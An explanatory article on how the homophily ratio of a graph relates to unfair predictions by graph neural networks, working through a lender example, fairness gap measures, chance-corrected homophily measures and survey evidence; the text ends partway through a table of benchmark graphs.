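# The homophily ratio of a graph and unfair predictions by graph-based models

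## What are graph-based models, and when are their predictions unfair?

The homophily ratio of a graph is the share of its connections that join two members of the same group, such as two women or two people from the same region. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning report this ratio because many models now predict something about a person partly from data about that person's contacts. If people mostly know members of their own group, such a model might treat the groups differently, and quite a few papers take a high ratio as a sign that it will. Whether this is correct depends on how the models work and on what counts as unfair.

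### A lender's graph

Suppose a lender has 20 applicants. It knows each person's income, savings and debts, and it uses their phone contacts as extra evidence about who will repay. In a graph of this data, each applicant is a node and each contact between two applicants is an edge. A node's degree is its number of edges, so someone with three contacts among the other applicants has degree 3. Income, savings and debts are features. The label is the outcome the lender wants to predict, here whether the person repays. The lender knows the labels of a few applicants who have borrowed before and has to predict the rest. A sensitive attribute is a protected or socially important trait, such as gender, race or age, that divides the applicants into groups. In this example there are two groups, A with twelve people and B with eight.

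Homophily is the tendency of similar nodes to have edges between them. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a review of the sociological evidence, defines it as the principle that contact between similar people occurs at a higher rate than contact between dissimilar people. *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2009) separates "choice homophily", where people pick similar friends, from "induced homophily", where they meet more people of their own kind. If most high school teachers are women and most investment bankers are men, friendships at work will mostly join people of the same gender, even if nobody considers gender when choosing friends. In the e-mail records of 30,396 people at an American university, the two processes reinforced each other. People met friends of friends, who were already similar to them, and a modest preference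 for similar people could grow into strong homophily. The lender can't tell from its contact list which process produced the connections.

Connected people can be similar in different ways. Contacts are useful to the lender if people who repay tend to know other people who repay, which is called label homophily. Sensitive homophily means that members of group A mostly know other members of group A, whatever their repayment record. A graph can have a lot of one and little of the other, so when a paper uses only the word "homophily", the reader has to work out which kind is meant.

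### What a graph neural network computes

The lender's problem is an example of node classification, which means predicting a node's label. The other common task is link prediction, which means predicting which missing edges should exist, as a social network does when it suggests friends. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, a survey by Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2023), describes the two tasks as closely related. In both, the model first computes a list of numbers for every node. It then turns one node's list into a predicted label, or two nodes' lists into a score for the possible edge between them.

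A graph neural network (GNN) computes those lists from a node's own features and those of its neighbours. The step that combines them is message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave it a general form while predicting the properties of molecules, where the nodes are atoms. For each node, the model computes a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up, and uses the total to update the node's own numbers. Several earlier models turned out to be special cases, among them the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, had introduced the year before. One round of message passing in a GCN is

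hᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ hⱼW / √(dᵢdⱼ) )

hⱼ is the model's current list of numbers for node j, which starts as the node's features, and hᵢ′ is the new list for node i. The sum runs over i and its neighbours, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the degrees of i and j, each plus one for the node's connection to itself. Training sets the weights W, and σ is a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero. Apart from W and σ, the formula is roughly a weighted average of the lists for a node and its neighbours.

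Suppose the only feature is savings, measured in months of expenses. Dana has four months of savings, and her three contacts have one, two and one. Assume that everyone has three contacts, so that each weight is 1/√(4 × 4), or a quarter. Leaving W and σ aside, Dana's new value is (4 + 1 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2. Eli also has four months of savings, but his contacts have five, five and six, so his new value is 5. After one round, Dana and Eli have different values only because of whom they know. A second round brings in contacts of contacts, and Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three rounds. Where most contacts are within the same group, averaging can also strengthen the differences between groups.

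To measure what the edges contribute to a prediction, researchers usually compare it with the prediction of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that takes in only a node's own features. Removing the neighbours from the GCN formula leaves an MLP. Kipf and Welling tested both models on three citation networks, in which the nodes are documents and the edges are citations. Using the edges raised accuracy from 55.1% to 81.5% on Cora, from 46.5% to 70.3% on Citeseer, and from 71.4% to 79.0% on Pubmed. The features and the training labels stayed the same, so the gain came from the citations.

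The comparison with an MLP matters even more for fairness. If members of group B have lower incomes, a model that uses income will approve fewer of them, with or without a graph. Qian, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* that GNNs can either inherit bias from the data or make it worse, and that studies in this area do not always include an MLP. Without one, researchers cannot tell which has happened, because a large gap between groups in a GNN's predictions could come entirely from the features.

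Even if a study includes an MLP, researchers have to select the GNN and the MLP by the same rule, because training produces many versions of each model and only one is kept. Qian and colleagues trained a GNN designed to be fair on a German credit dataset and applied three selection rules from the literature. Depending on the rule, the difference between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions was 2.6, 5.6 or 8.2 percentage points. When the results of two papers differ by this much, the cause may be the selection rule rather than the graphs.

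### Two measures of unequal treatment

Withholding the sensitive attribute from a model is an ineffective way to prevent unfairness, according to *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), because other features often reveal the attribute. In a graph, a person's contacts may reveal it as well. Researchers therefore compare the model's predictions across groups, mostly with two measures.

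The first comes from statistical parity. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define this as the condition that the people who receive a given decision have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. For the lender, it comes to the same thing as approving equal percentages of both groups. The statistical parity gap measures the departure from it:

parity gap = | P(approved, given group A) − P(approved, given group B) |

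The second measure looks only at people whose true outcome is favourable. Hardt and colleagues proposed it with loans in mind: people who pay back their loans should have had an equal chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The equal opportunity gap is therefore

opportunity gap = | P(approved, given A and repays) − P(approved, given B and repays) |

To compute either gap for the 20 applicants, suppose that one could know what each of them would do with a loan, and that the lender's model produced these decisions:

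| | Group A (12 people) | Group B (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 8 | 2 |
| Would repay, refused | 1 | 2 |
| Would default, approved | 1 | 0 |
| Would default, refused | 2 | 4 |

The model approves 9 of the 12 people in group A (75%) and 2 of the 8 in group B (25%), so the parity gap is 50 percentage points. Among those who would repay, it approves 8 of 9 in group A (89%) and 2 of 4 in group B (50%), so the equal opportunity gap is 39 points.

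Papers usually publish the absolute value of these gaps, as in the formulas above, so a gap of 50 points would look the same if group B were the favoured one. Readers need the approval rates to tell whether the minority lost out. The gaps can also change a lot when a group is small. One more approval among group B's four repayers would cut the equal opportunity gap from 39 points to 14.

### A gap without any error

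If the lender's model were perfect, it would approve everyone who would repay and nobody else. It would approve 9 of 12 people in group A and 4 of 8 in group B. The equal opportunity gap would be zero, since everyone who would repay gets a loan. The parity gap would still be 25 points, because 75% of group A would repay and only 50% of group B would.

This holds in general. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, three researchers at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, write a group's approval rate q as

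q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where p is the share of the group that would repay, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of repayers whom the model approves, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of defaulters whom it approves. A perfect model has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, which leaves q = p. Its parity gap is exactly the difference between the groups' true repayment rates. In their own invented example, 2,000 of 6,000 experienced workers repay a mortgage on time, against 200 of 2,000 young workers. The rates are 33% and 10%, so a model that never made a mistake would show a parity gap of 23 points.

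The lender can close the gap in approval rates only by making more mistakes. It could refuse three people in group A who would have repaid. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 50%, but there would be an equal opportunity gap of 33 points at group A's expense. Or it could approve two people in group B who will default. Both approval rates would then be 75% and every repayer would still get a loan, but half of group B's defaulters would have debts they cannot pay, while none of group A's would. Bargh and colleagues prove that if the TPR and the FPR are each equal across the groups, statistical parity can hold only if the groups have the same true rate or the TPR equals the FPR. In the second case, the model approves repayers and defaulters equally often, so it is no better than a lottery at telling them apart.

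Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in statistical parity, since it rules out a perfect predictor, which could hardly be called discriminatory. Parity can also be too lenient. A lender can satisfy it by accepting reliable applicants from one group and unreliable ones from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. The researchers point out that this can happen without ill will when the model has little training data on one group, as may well be the case for a minority.

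The parity gap is still useful because the labels, which the last few paragraphs assumed were correct, may be wrong. Bargh and colleagues think it is reasonable to trust records of repayment, which either happened or did not, but much less reasonable to trust records of past hiring decisions, which may contain the discrimination one wants to detect. A model that reproduced those hiring records perfectly would have an equal opportunity gap of zero but would be as unfair as the original decisions. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, recommends statistical parity when flawed or biased measurement makes the label untrustworthy, but warns that it misleads when the groups' true rates differ. Both problems can be present in the same dataset. Even a lender's records are incomplete, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A parity gap in a GNN's predictions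 is therefore hard to interpret without the groups' recorded outcome rates, a judgment of how far to trust those records, and the gap of an MLP trained on the same features.

### The claim about homophily

Many researchers regard sensitive homophily as itself a source of unfairness. Chen and colleagues call a graph "highly biased" if every edge joins two people with the same sensitive attribute, even before anyone has trained a model on it. *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) calls sensitive homophily a dominant type of bias in graph structure. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) connects homophily with the visibility of minorities in rankings and recommendations.

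Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* that when people's neighbours mostly belong to their own group, repeated message passing amplifies whatever the group has in common. The predictions then come to depend on group membership, even though the model never received the sensitive attribute. Lu, Tian and colleagues also note that homophily alone does not determine how strongly an edge affects message passing, so their method singles out within-group edges that also touch a high-degree node or form part of a triangle. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) examines a wider range of structural differences between groups.

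The claim that a high share of within-group edges leads to biased predictions for minorities depends on four conditions. The ratio has to mean that people's neighbourhoods are more segregated than they would be by chance. Message passing has to turn that segregation into different predictions. The difference has to be larger than an MLP would produce from the features alone, and the minority has to be the group that is disadvantaged by the difference.

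## What does the homophily ratio measure, and what does it hide?

A high homophily ratio is evidence of segregation only if it is higher than it would be in a graph where people ignored group membership. The ratio also depends on group sizes, so in many graphs a high ratio is no higher than this baseline.

Suppose the lender's business has grown and its graph now has 1,000 edges. Group A, the majority, has 850 edges among its own members. Group B, the minority, has 50, and the other 100 edges run between the groups. The homophily ratio of this graph is therefore

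h = (850 + 50) / 1,000 = 0.90

### Versions of the ratio

The 0.90 is a sensitive homophily ratio because the formula here compares people's groups. If the lender instead counted the edges that join two repayers or two defaulters, the same formula would give a label homophily ratio. *DuConTE* (2026), a paper about graphs whose nodes carry text, uses the full name "label homophily ratio" and reports 0.81 for Cora, one of the citation networks on which Kipf and Welling tested the GCN. *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025), a survey, calls the version with sensitive attributes "fairness homophily" and stresses that it differs from the usual one. Other texts are less precise. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026), for example, uses "homophily ratio" for both labels and other attributes.

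Each person also has a local homophily ratio. If two of Dana's three contacts belong to her group, her local group ratio is 0.67. If one of the three shares her repayment record, her local label ratio is 0.33. The node-averaged ratio, or node homophily, is the average of everyone's local ratios. It counts everyone equally, whereas someone with fifty contacts affects h fifty times as much as someone with one.

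The lender can also compute a ratio for each group. An edge has two ends, so group A has 1,700 edge ends from the 850 edges within it and 100 from its edges to group B. The within-group share for A is therefore 1,700 out of 1,800, or 0.94. For B it is 100 out of 200, or 0.50. If B makes up 20% of the applicants and each applicant's local ratio equals their group's share, the node-averaged ratio is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86, slightly below the edge ratio of 0.90. People with no contacts have no local ratio, and *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) leaves them out of the average.

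Social scientists had measures of this kind long before graph neural networks existed. The E-I index, which Krackhardt and Stern introduced in 1988, subtracts the number of internal edges from the number of external ones and divides by the total. For the lender's graph it is (100 − 900)/1,000 = −0.8. Since the index equals 1 − 2h, it contains the same information as the homophily ratio on a reversed scale. An E-I index of 0 means that half of the edges cross group lines. *Homophily in Complex Networks* (Saxena, Kumar and Meena, 2025), which reviews sixteen measures of homophily, points out that this is not the same as random mixing.

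Coleman's index, from 1958, was an early attempt to allow for group size. *Overall Behavioural Index (OBI) For Measuring Segregation* (2021) writes it for each group as

(T − N) / (1 − N)

where T is the group's within-group share and N is its share of the population. With B at 20% of the applicants, the index is (0.50 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.38 for B and (0.94 − 0.80)/0.20 = 0.72 for A. When a group has fewer internal edges than chance would produce, *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (2026) divides by the chance level instead, so that complete avoidance always gives −1. The name is not a reliable guide to the formula, however. *Homophily Within and Across Groups* (2024) uses "Coleman index" for a different measure, the assortativity coefficient, which gives one value for the whole network.

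### How high would the ratio be by chance?

Imagine cutting each of the lender's 1,000 edges in half and joining the 2,000 loose ends again at random. Everyone keeps the same number of contacts, but group membership no longer plays any part in who is connected to whom. Researchers call this the configuration model. Group A has 1,800 of the ends, or 90%, so the probability that both ends of an edge fall in A is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For B it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance baseline is the sum of the two:

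baseline = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82

About 820 edges would lie within groups if edges formed without regard to group. The lender's graph has 900, so segregation can account for only about 80 of them.

The homophily ratio expected by chance rises as groups become more unequal in size. In *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) compare two random graphs with 100 nodes each. Neither graph has any homophily, because every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge. The expected ratio is 0.5 when the two groups are equal in size, but 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.9608 when one group has 98 nodes and the other has two.

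This makes it hard to use the ratio as a measure of bias, as Chen and colleagues do in their survey when they call a graph with a ratio of 1 "highly biased". At exactly 1 the groups are indeed completely separate, provided that both have edges. But with groups of 98 and two nodes, random mixing alone gives a ratio of about 0.96, which a reader will naturally take as nearly as bad. Chen and colleagues also give the assortativity coefficient, which corrects for chance, but they wrongly state that a value of 0 means that all edges run between different groups, rather than that the groups mix at random.

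A graph with a lower homophily ratio can be more segregated than one with a higher ratio. In another comparison by Mironov and Prokhorenkova, the first graph has 90% of its nodes in one group and 10% in the other. Its edges form regardless of group, which gives a ratio of 0.82. The second graph has two equal groups, and two nodes are connected with probability 0.3 if they share a group and 0.2 if they do not. This graph has a ratio of only 0.6, even though it is the one with homophily.

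The same thing happens with label homophily in GNN benchmark datasets. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (Platonov, Babenko and colleagues, 2023) reports a ratio of 0.84 for a dataset named questions and 0.81 for Cora. These ratios are similar, but questions has two very unequal classes and a chance baseline of about 0.84, so its edges hardly depend on the labels. Cora has seven classes and a baseline of about 0.17, so its edges depend strongly on the labels.

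### Subtracting the baseline

Platonov and colleagues derive a corrected measure in two steps. They subtract the chance baseline from the ratio, so that random mixing gives 0. Then they divide by the largest excess that the graph could have had, so that complete separation gives 1:

adjusted homophily = (h − Σₖ pₖ²) / (1 − Σₖ pₖ²)

Here pₖ is group k's share of all edge ends, and Σₖ pₖ² is the baseline. The lender's graph has an adjusted homophily of (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, so its excess over the baseline is 44% of what complete separation would produce.

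The formula for adjusted homophily is older than GNNs. Newman introduced it as the assortativity coefficient in *Mixing patterns in networks* (2003) and used it, among other things, on sexual partnerships in San Francisco, where it came to 0.62 for race. It stayed rare in machine learning on graphs, and Platonov and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper in the field that measured homophily with it. They also relate it to Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. Suppose that, for every edge, one guesses the group of the person at each end by naming the group of the person at the other end. The homophily ratio is the accuracy of these guesses, and adjusted homophily is their Cohen's kappa. Like any accuracy, the ratio is misleading when one group is much larger than the other.

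With only two groups, a little algebra turns the formula into something simpler:

adjusted homophily = (within-group share of A) + (within-group share of B) − 1

For the lender this is 0.94 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.44 again. Two groups with shares of 0.72 each would have the same adjusted homophily, but their members' surroundings would be quite different. In the lender's graph, members of A have 94% of their contacts in their own group, compared with 90% expected by chance, while members of B have 50%, compared with 10%. So the majority's surroundings are close to random and the minority's are far from it, even though the 100 edges between the groups make up half of B's contacts and only a small part of A's. A GNN averages over each person's own contacts, so these shares describe its input better than any single number for the whole graph.

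To see how much the ratio leaves out, compare the lender's graph with three others that have the same number of edges and the same ratio:

| Edges within A | Edges within B | Edges between | Ratio | Chance baseline | Adjusted homophily | Within-group share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 450 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 850 | 50 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 890 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
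| 900 | 0 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

In the last graph, no member of B has a contact in B, yet a paper that reported only the ratio would describe the graph as strongly homophilous.

### What should a good measure do?

Platonov and colleagues listed the properties a homophily measure needs for its values to be comparable across datasets. All graphs without edges between groups should get the same maximum value, and all graphs without edges within groups should get the same minimum. Random mixing should give the same value whatever the number and sizes of the groups, a property they call a constant baseline. Adding an empty group should not change the value. The measure should also be monotone, rising with each edge added within a group and falling with each edge added between groups.

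Platonov and colleagues checked four measures: the homophily ratio, the node-averaged ratio, adjusted homophily and class homophily. Class homophily is calculated by taking each group's within-group share, subtracting the group's share of the population, dropping any negative results, adding up the rest and dividing by the number of groups minus one. None of the four measures had every property, and the researchers left open whether any measure could.

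Mironov and Prokhorenkova then constructed one. They call it unbiased homophily, and the version they recommend in practice is

unbiased homophily = Σᵢ﹤ⱼ (√(cᵢᵢcⱼⱼ) − cᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ﹤ⱼ (√(cᵢᵢcⱼⱼ) + cᵢⱼ)

where cᵢᵢ is the share of all edges that lie within group i, and cᵢⱼ is half the share that run between groups i and j. The sums go over all pairs of different groups. Under random mixing, cᵢⱼ equals √(cᵢᵢcⱼⱼ), so the measure is 0. It is 1 if no edges run between groups. For the lender's graph, c is 0.85 within A, 0.05 within B and 0.05 between them. The square root of 0.85 × 0.05 is 0.206, which gives (0.206 − 0.05)/(0.206 + 0.05) = 0.61.

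| Measure | Fixed maximum | Fixed minimum | Constant baseline | Ignores empty groups | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily ratio | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Node-averaged ratio | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Class homophily | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Adjusted homophily | yes | no | yes | yes | only at higher values |
| Unbiased homophily | yes | with an exception | yes | yes | with an exception |

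The ratio has every property except the constant baseline, and that is a serious gap, because comparing datasets with different group sizes is what many papers use it for. The node-averaged ratio has the same problem and is not monotone either. If two people have no contacts in their own groups, removing an edge between them can leave their local ratios at zero and the average unchanged. (Mironov and Prokhorenkova give this example themselves, although their summary table lists the measure as monotone.)

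Class homophily corrects for group size, but it measures size by counting nodes when it should count edge ends, and it ignores groups whose nodes connect to other groups more often than chance would predict. Platonov and colleagues show the consequences with an artificial graph. Four red nodes are all connected to one another, and each also has three blue neighbours with no other edges. Half of each red node's neighbours are red, but only a quarter of all nodes are, so red contributes an excess of 0.25. Blue nodes have no blue neighbours, but the formula replaces their negative value with zero. Class homophily is therefore 0.25, while adjusted homophily is −0.5. In larger graphs of the same design, class homophily approaches 0.5.

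The faults of adjusted homophily appear only with three or more groups. If every node of a fully connected graph belongs to a different group, adjusted homophily is −0.50 for three nodes and −0.33 for four, rather than −1, although neither graph has any edges within a group. Mironov and Prokhorenkova count this as a flaw. Newman had already defended it in 2003, arguing that with many groups random mixing mostly pairs people who differ, so a network with no within-group edges is closer to random than one with only within-group edges. Adjusted homophily also lacks monotonicity, which is harder to defend. In a graph with four groups, Mironov and Prokhorenkova remove an edge between two groups, and adjusted homophily falls from −0.40 to −0.60 when it should rise. Most fairness research uses only two groups. The measure is then the sum of the two within-group shares minus 1, so it is −1 when all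 edges run between the groups, and every added edge moves it in the right direction.

Unbiased homophily can also mislead. If only one group has internal edges, the square root is zero and the measure falls to −1, its minimum. This happens in the last graph in the table of four, even though 900 of its 1,000 edges lie within group A. Mironov and Prokhorenkova offer a longer formula that avoids this problem, but they recommend the short one because such cases are rare in real datasets. The problem is more common when a minority is very small, so a researcher who finds a value of −1 should check the edge counts before drawing conclusions.

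The choice of measure can change which of two graphs counts as more homophilous. Mironov and Prokhorenkova drew 1,000 pairs of molecules from a chemical dataset, treated atom types as groups, and checked whether different measures ranked each pair the same way. The homophily ratio agreed with the node-averaged ratio on 91% of the pairs, with adjusted homophily on 73%, and with class homophily on 60%. In another chemical dataset, the ratio and class homophily agreed on only 30% of the pairs. Agreement was higher among 21 node classification datasets, which differ more from one another, but the ratio and adjusted homophily still disagreed on about one pair in five.

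All these measures treat edges between groups as interchangeable, so when there are more than two groups, they hide which groups connect to which. Platonov and colleagues propose label informativeness, the share of the uncertainty about a node's label that is removed by knowing a neighbour's label. If nodes of class 1 connect only to class 4, and nodes of class 2 only to class 3, the graph has no label homophily but a label informativeness of 1. They generated graphs with four equal classes and ran more than 20,000 experiments for each of four GNNs. The accuracy of a GCN had a rank correlation of 0.76 with label informativeness and only 0.19 with adjusted homophily. The same formula works for sensitive attributes. In the lender's graph it gives 0.19, so knowing one contact's group removes about a fifth of the uncertainty about a person's own group.

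### The dispute over unequal groups

Platonov and colleagues recommend adjusted homophily because it was the only one of their four measures with a constant baseline. Karimi and Oliveira (2023), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, object to the same measure under its older name, partly because it does not allow for group size. The constant baseline is supposed to allow for group size, but the two teams hold different things constant, so neither is necessarily mistaken.

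Karimi and Oliveira generate random networks in which two groups prefer their own members equally strongly. An edge between two people of the same group gets a weight of h, which here is the strength of that preference, and an edge between groups gets 1 − h. When h is 0.8 and the groups are equal in size, the assortativity coefficient is 0.6. As the minority shrinks, the coefficient falls towards 0, even though h stays the same.

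The lender's graph is almost a case of this. With a preference of 0.8 and a minority of 20%, Karimi and Oliveira's formulas predict that 1,000 edges will split into about 842 within the majority, 53 within the minority and 105 between them. Adjusted homophily is then 0.44, well below the 0.6 that the same preference produces in equal groups, because members of the minority have fewer contacts. They prefer their own group, which is small, so they have only about 10% of the edge ends despite being 20% of the population. Adjusted homophily takes everyone's number of contacts as given and compares how the edge ends pair up with random pairing. Karimi and Oliveira want to recover the preference from the group sizes and the edges, so they think the measure should also account for the minority's small number of contacts. *A Guide to Higher-Order Homophily* (2026) also mentions this kind of criticism,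 both for unequal groups and for networks where the number of contacts depends on the group.

To fix this, they divide the share of edges between each pair of groups by the product of the groups' population shares before computing the coefficient. They call the result "adjusted nominal assortativity", which is easy to confuse with adjusted homophily. The difference matters on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, where women are 6% of the users in their data. Their edge counts give a homophily ratio of 0.90 for gender, the same as in the lender's graph, but the chance baseline is also 0.90. (Two column headings in their table seem to be swapped, since the counts reproduce their published coefficients only if 1,381,069 edges lie within the majority and 149,069 run between the groups.) Adjusted homophily is 0.04, which suggests that gender hardly matters for who works with whom, while their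 measure gives 0.15.

The choice of measure can determine whether segregation appears to rise, fall or stay about the same. Between 1980 and 2010, the share of women among computer scientists in the publication database DBLP grew from 11% to 21%. According to Karimi and Oliveira's counts, the homophily ratio for co-authors fell from 0.84 to 0.72, while adjusted homophily rose from 0.06 to 0.10. Karimi and Oliveira's own measure stayed nearly the same, at 0.16 and 0.14.

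Mironov and Prokhorenkova object to the remedy, proving that Karimi and Oliveira's formula has neither a fixed maximum nor a constant baseline. This is true of the formula as printed, because the shares no longer add up to 1 after the division. The printed formula would give about 0.8 for GitHub, but the published value is 0.15. Karimi and Oliveira seem to have rescaled the shares to add up to 1 before computing their results, since that yields 0.15. The rescaling also restores the fixed maximum and the constant baseline.

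The two sides agree more than their papers suggest. With two groups, dividing by the group sizes leaves unbiased homophily unchanged, so it already contains the correction that Karimi and Oliveira want. It comes to 0.15 for GitHub, and to 0.16 and 0.14 for the two years of DBLP, matching their figures. Prokhorenkova co-wrote both the paper that recommends adjusted homophily and the one that replaces it with unbiased homophily. In *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities*, Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2024) count the ways to wire a network with a given number of edges between groups, then estimate which strength of preference makes the observed network most likely. For two groups, an approximate version of their method has a simple formula, and doubling its estimate and subtracting 1 gives unbiased homophily. The lender's graph has an estimated preference of 0.80 by this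 method.

Sajjadi and colleagues also compared their estimate with the assortativity coefficient on real networks. The two rose and fell together in high schools, where the numbers of boys and girls were almost equal, but not in scientific co-authorship networks, where women were a minority of varying size. In simulations, the estimate was less accurate when people often befriended friends of friends, although the error never exceeded 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and was small in homophilous networks.

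Karimi and Oliveira raise a second objection, which applies to any single measure. If the minority prefers its own members with a strength of 0.8 and the majority prefers its own with a strength of only 0.2, the assortativity coefficient and their corrected version of it are both 0, as if neither group had a preference. Once the total number of edges is fixed, a graph with two groups still has two free quantities, such as the two within-group shares, so any measure that combines them into one number will give some different graphs the same value.

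Adjusted homophily together with the two within-group shares seems the better choice for assessing the fairness of a GNN, because the model uses people's actual contacts, whatever their preferences. Unbiased homophily is more suitable for comparing how strongly people sort themselves in networks with minorities of different sizes, but it does not reveal the cause. Happenhofer, Loomba and colleagues (2026), in *Unified framework for measuring segregation resolves how social and geographical space jointly shape connections*, imagine two societies with the same people living in the same places. In the first, people make friends only with those who live nearby, and most friendships stay within a group because the groups live in different areas. In the second, distance matters less but people prefer their own group. Both societies have the same numbers of edges within and between the groups, so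 any measure that depends only on these numbers is the same for both. However, a different housing policy might reduce segregation much more in the first society.

### What to report beside the ratio

The most useful figures to report alongside a homophily ratio are the number of edges within each group, the number between each pair of groups, and the number of people in each group. From these, readers can compute the chance baseline, the within-group shares and any of the corrected measures, but not the node-averaged ratio. Karimi and Oliveira's table makes this possible for GitHub and DBLP. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* gives a more compact summary, listing the balance of the groups, the assortativity coefficient and each group's mean degree. In one of its friendship networks, for example, the larger group makes up 66% of the people, the coefficient is 0.06, and the mean degrees are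 53 and 51, so there is little segregation and neither group is much better connected than the other.

A paper should state which attribute the ratio refers to, and give the label ratio and the sensitive ratio separately if it has both. If it reports an average of local ratios, it should explain how it handled people without contacts and show how the local ratios vary within each group. For example, if half of group B's contacts belong to B, this could mean that everyone in B has a mixed circle, or that half of them know only members of B and the other half know no one in B.

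The error in adjusted homophily is worth estimating when a minority group is small. Newman's method removes each edge in turn, recalculates the coefficient, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the lender's graph, which has an adjusted homophily of 0.44, this gives a standard error of about 0.05. More than half of the variance comes from the 50 edges within group B, which are only 5% of all edges.

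Readers also need to know where the edges come from, because the sampling method can distort the ratio when a graph contains only some of the real connections. *Dirichlet Meets Horvitz and Thompson* (2025) corrects for this by giving more weight to edges that were less likely to be sampled, and recovers the full graph's ratio with negligible bias. Edge direction also matters, because following someone is different from being followed. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that no measure for directed graphs can have all the properties they require, so the separate counts are especially useful for these graphs.

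The raw ratio is still worth reporting. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* compares it with a relative measure of homophily and finds that fairness metrics based on exposure (how visible each group is in a ranking) respond mainly to the raw ratio.

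## How much does homophily vary across real social networks?

Homophily ratios for real social networks range from below 0.4 to above 0.95. Group sizes explain part of this variation, as they did in the lender's graph, but the choice of attribute matters at least as much. In two large samples from the Slovak social network Pokec, about 95% of links join people from the same region. In the full Pokec network, fewer than half of links join people of the same gender.

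### Friends and confidants in surveys

Much of the evidence that McPherson and colleagues review comes from surveys and school studies in the United States. They conclude that race and ethnicity divide personal networks most strongly, followed in rough order by age, religion, education, occupation and gender. They also distinguish "baseline homophily", which follows from group sizes alone, from "inbreeding homophily", which is any homophily beyond that. A raw homophily ratio includes both, while adjusted homophily measures only the second.

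One national survey in the review asked American adults who they discuss important matters with. The racial diversity of these confidants was less than one seventh of what random choice from the population would produce. Educational diversity was about half of the random level, age diversity about 60% and gender diversity about 70%. Only 8% of people with two or more confidants named anyone of another race.

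These percentages account for group sizes, so they are easier to compare than raw ratios. However, they describe the mix of people in someone's circle, whereas a homophily ratio counts similar pairs. McPherson and colleagues note that the two measures correlate at only 0.47 to 0.63, so the ranking of the attributes is more reliable than the exact differences between them.

Homophily also changes with age. In one school study, third graders had two thirds of the cross-race friendships that chance would produce, while middle school pupils had 10%. Adjusted homophily is 1 minus the ratio of actual to expected cross-group edges, so it was about 0.33 in third grade and 0.90 in middle school. Gender homophily falls with age instead, as boys and girls play apart in the early grades and mix more from puberty on.

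White Americans have the most racially uniform networks, largely because they make up so much of the population. Black Americans' networks depart further from chance, with more same-race contacts than their share of the population would predict. Marriage among American Jews is an extreme case. Jews made up less than 2% of the population, but 80% of their marriages were to other Jews. A homophily ratio for the whole country would barely reflect this. If Jews were exactly 2% of the population, the ratio for Jews and non-Jews would be 0.99, compared with 0.96 by chance.

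The review's evidence on income and politics is less exact. Social class is related to income but distinct from it. In most of the countries studied, friendships were least likely to cross the class line between owners and employees, though Sweden was an exception. Adults tend to associate with people who share their politics, but it is unclear whether they do so because of politics or because of other similarities that go along with political views. People also assume that their friends agree with them, partly because friends avoid subjects on which they differ, so surveys that ask people about their friends' opinions will overstate political homophily.

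### The graphs in fairness research

Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, built three graphs that have become standard in research on fair GNNs. Pokec-z and Pokec-n come from a 2012 copy of Pokec. Each contains users from two major regions of a province, with region as the sensitive attribute and field of work as the label. The third graph has 403 NBA players, with edges from Twitter. Its sensitive attribute is whether a player is American, and its label is whether the player earns more than the median salary. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, give sensitive homophily ratios of 0.951 for Pokec-z, 0.953 for Pokec-n and 0.724 for the NBA graph.

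Qian and colleagues added two graphs in which an edge means that one Twitter user follows another. The Sport graph contains NBA basketball players and MLB baseball players, with race as the sensitive attribute and the sport as the label. The Occupation graph contains people in psychology or computer science, with gender as the sensitive attribute and the field as the label. In the Sport graph, 113,198 of 136,427 edges join athletes of the same race, which gives a homophily ratio of 0.83. In the Occupation graph, 27,292 of 44,166 edges join people of the same gender, which gives a ratio of 0.62.

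| Graph | Sensitive attribute | People | Smaller group | Ratio | Chance baseline | Adjusted homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Region | 67,797 | 35% | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
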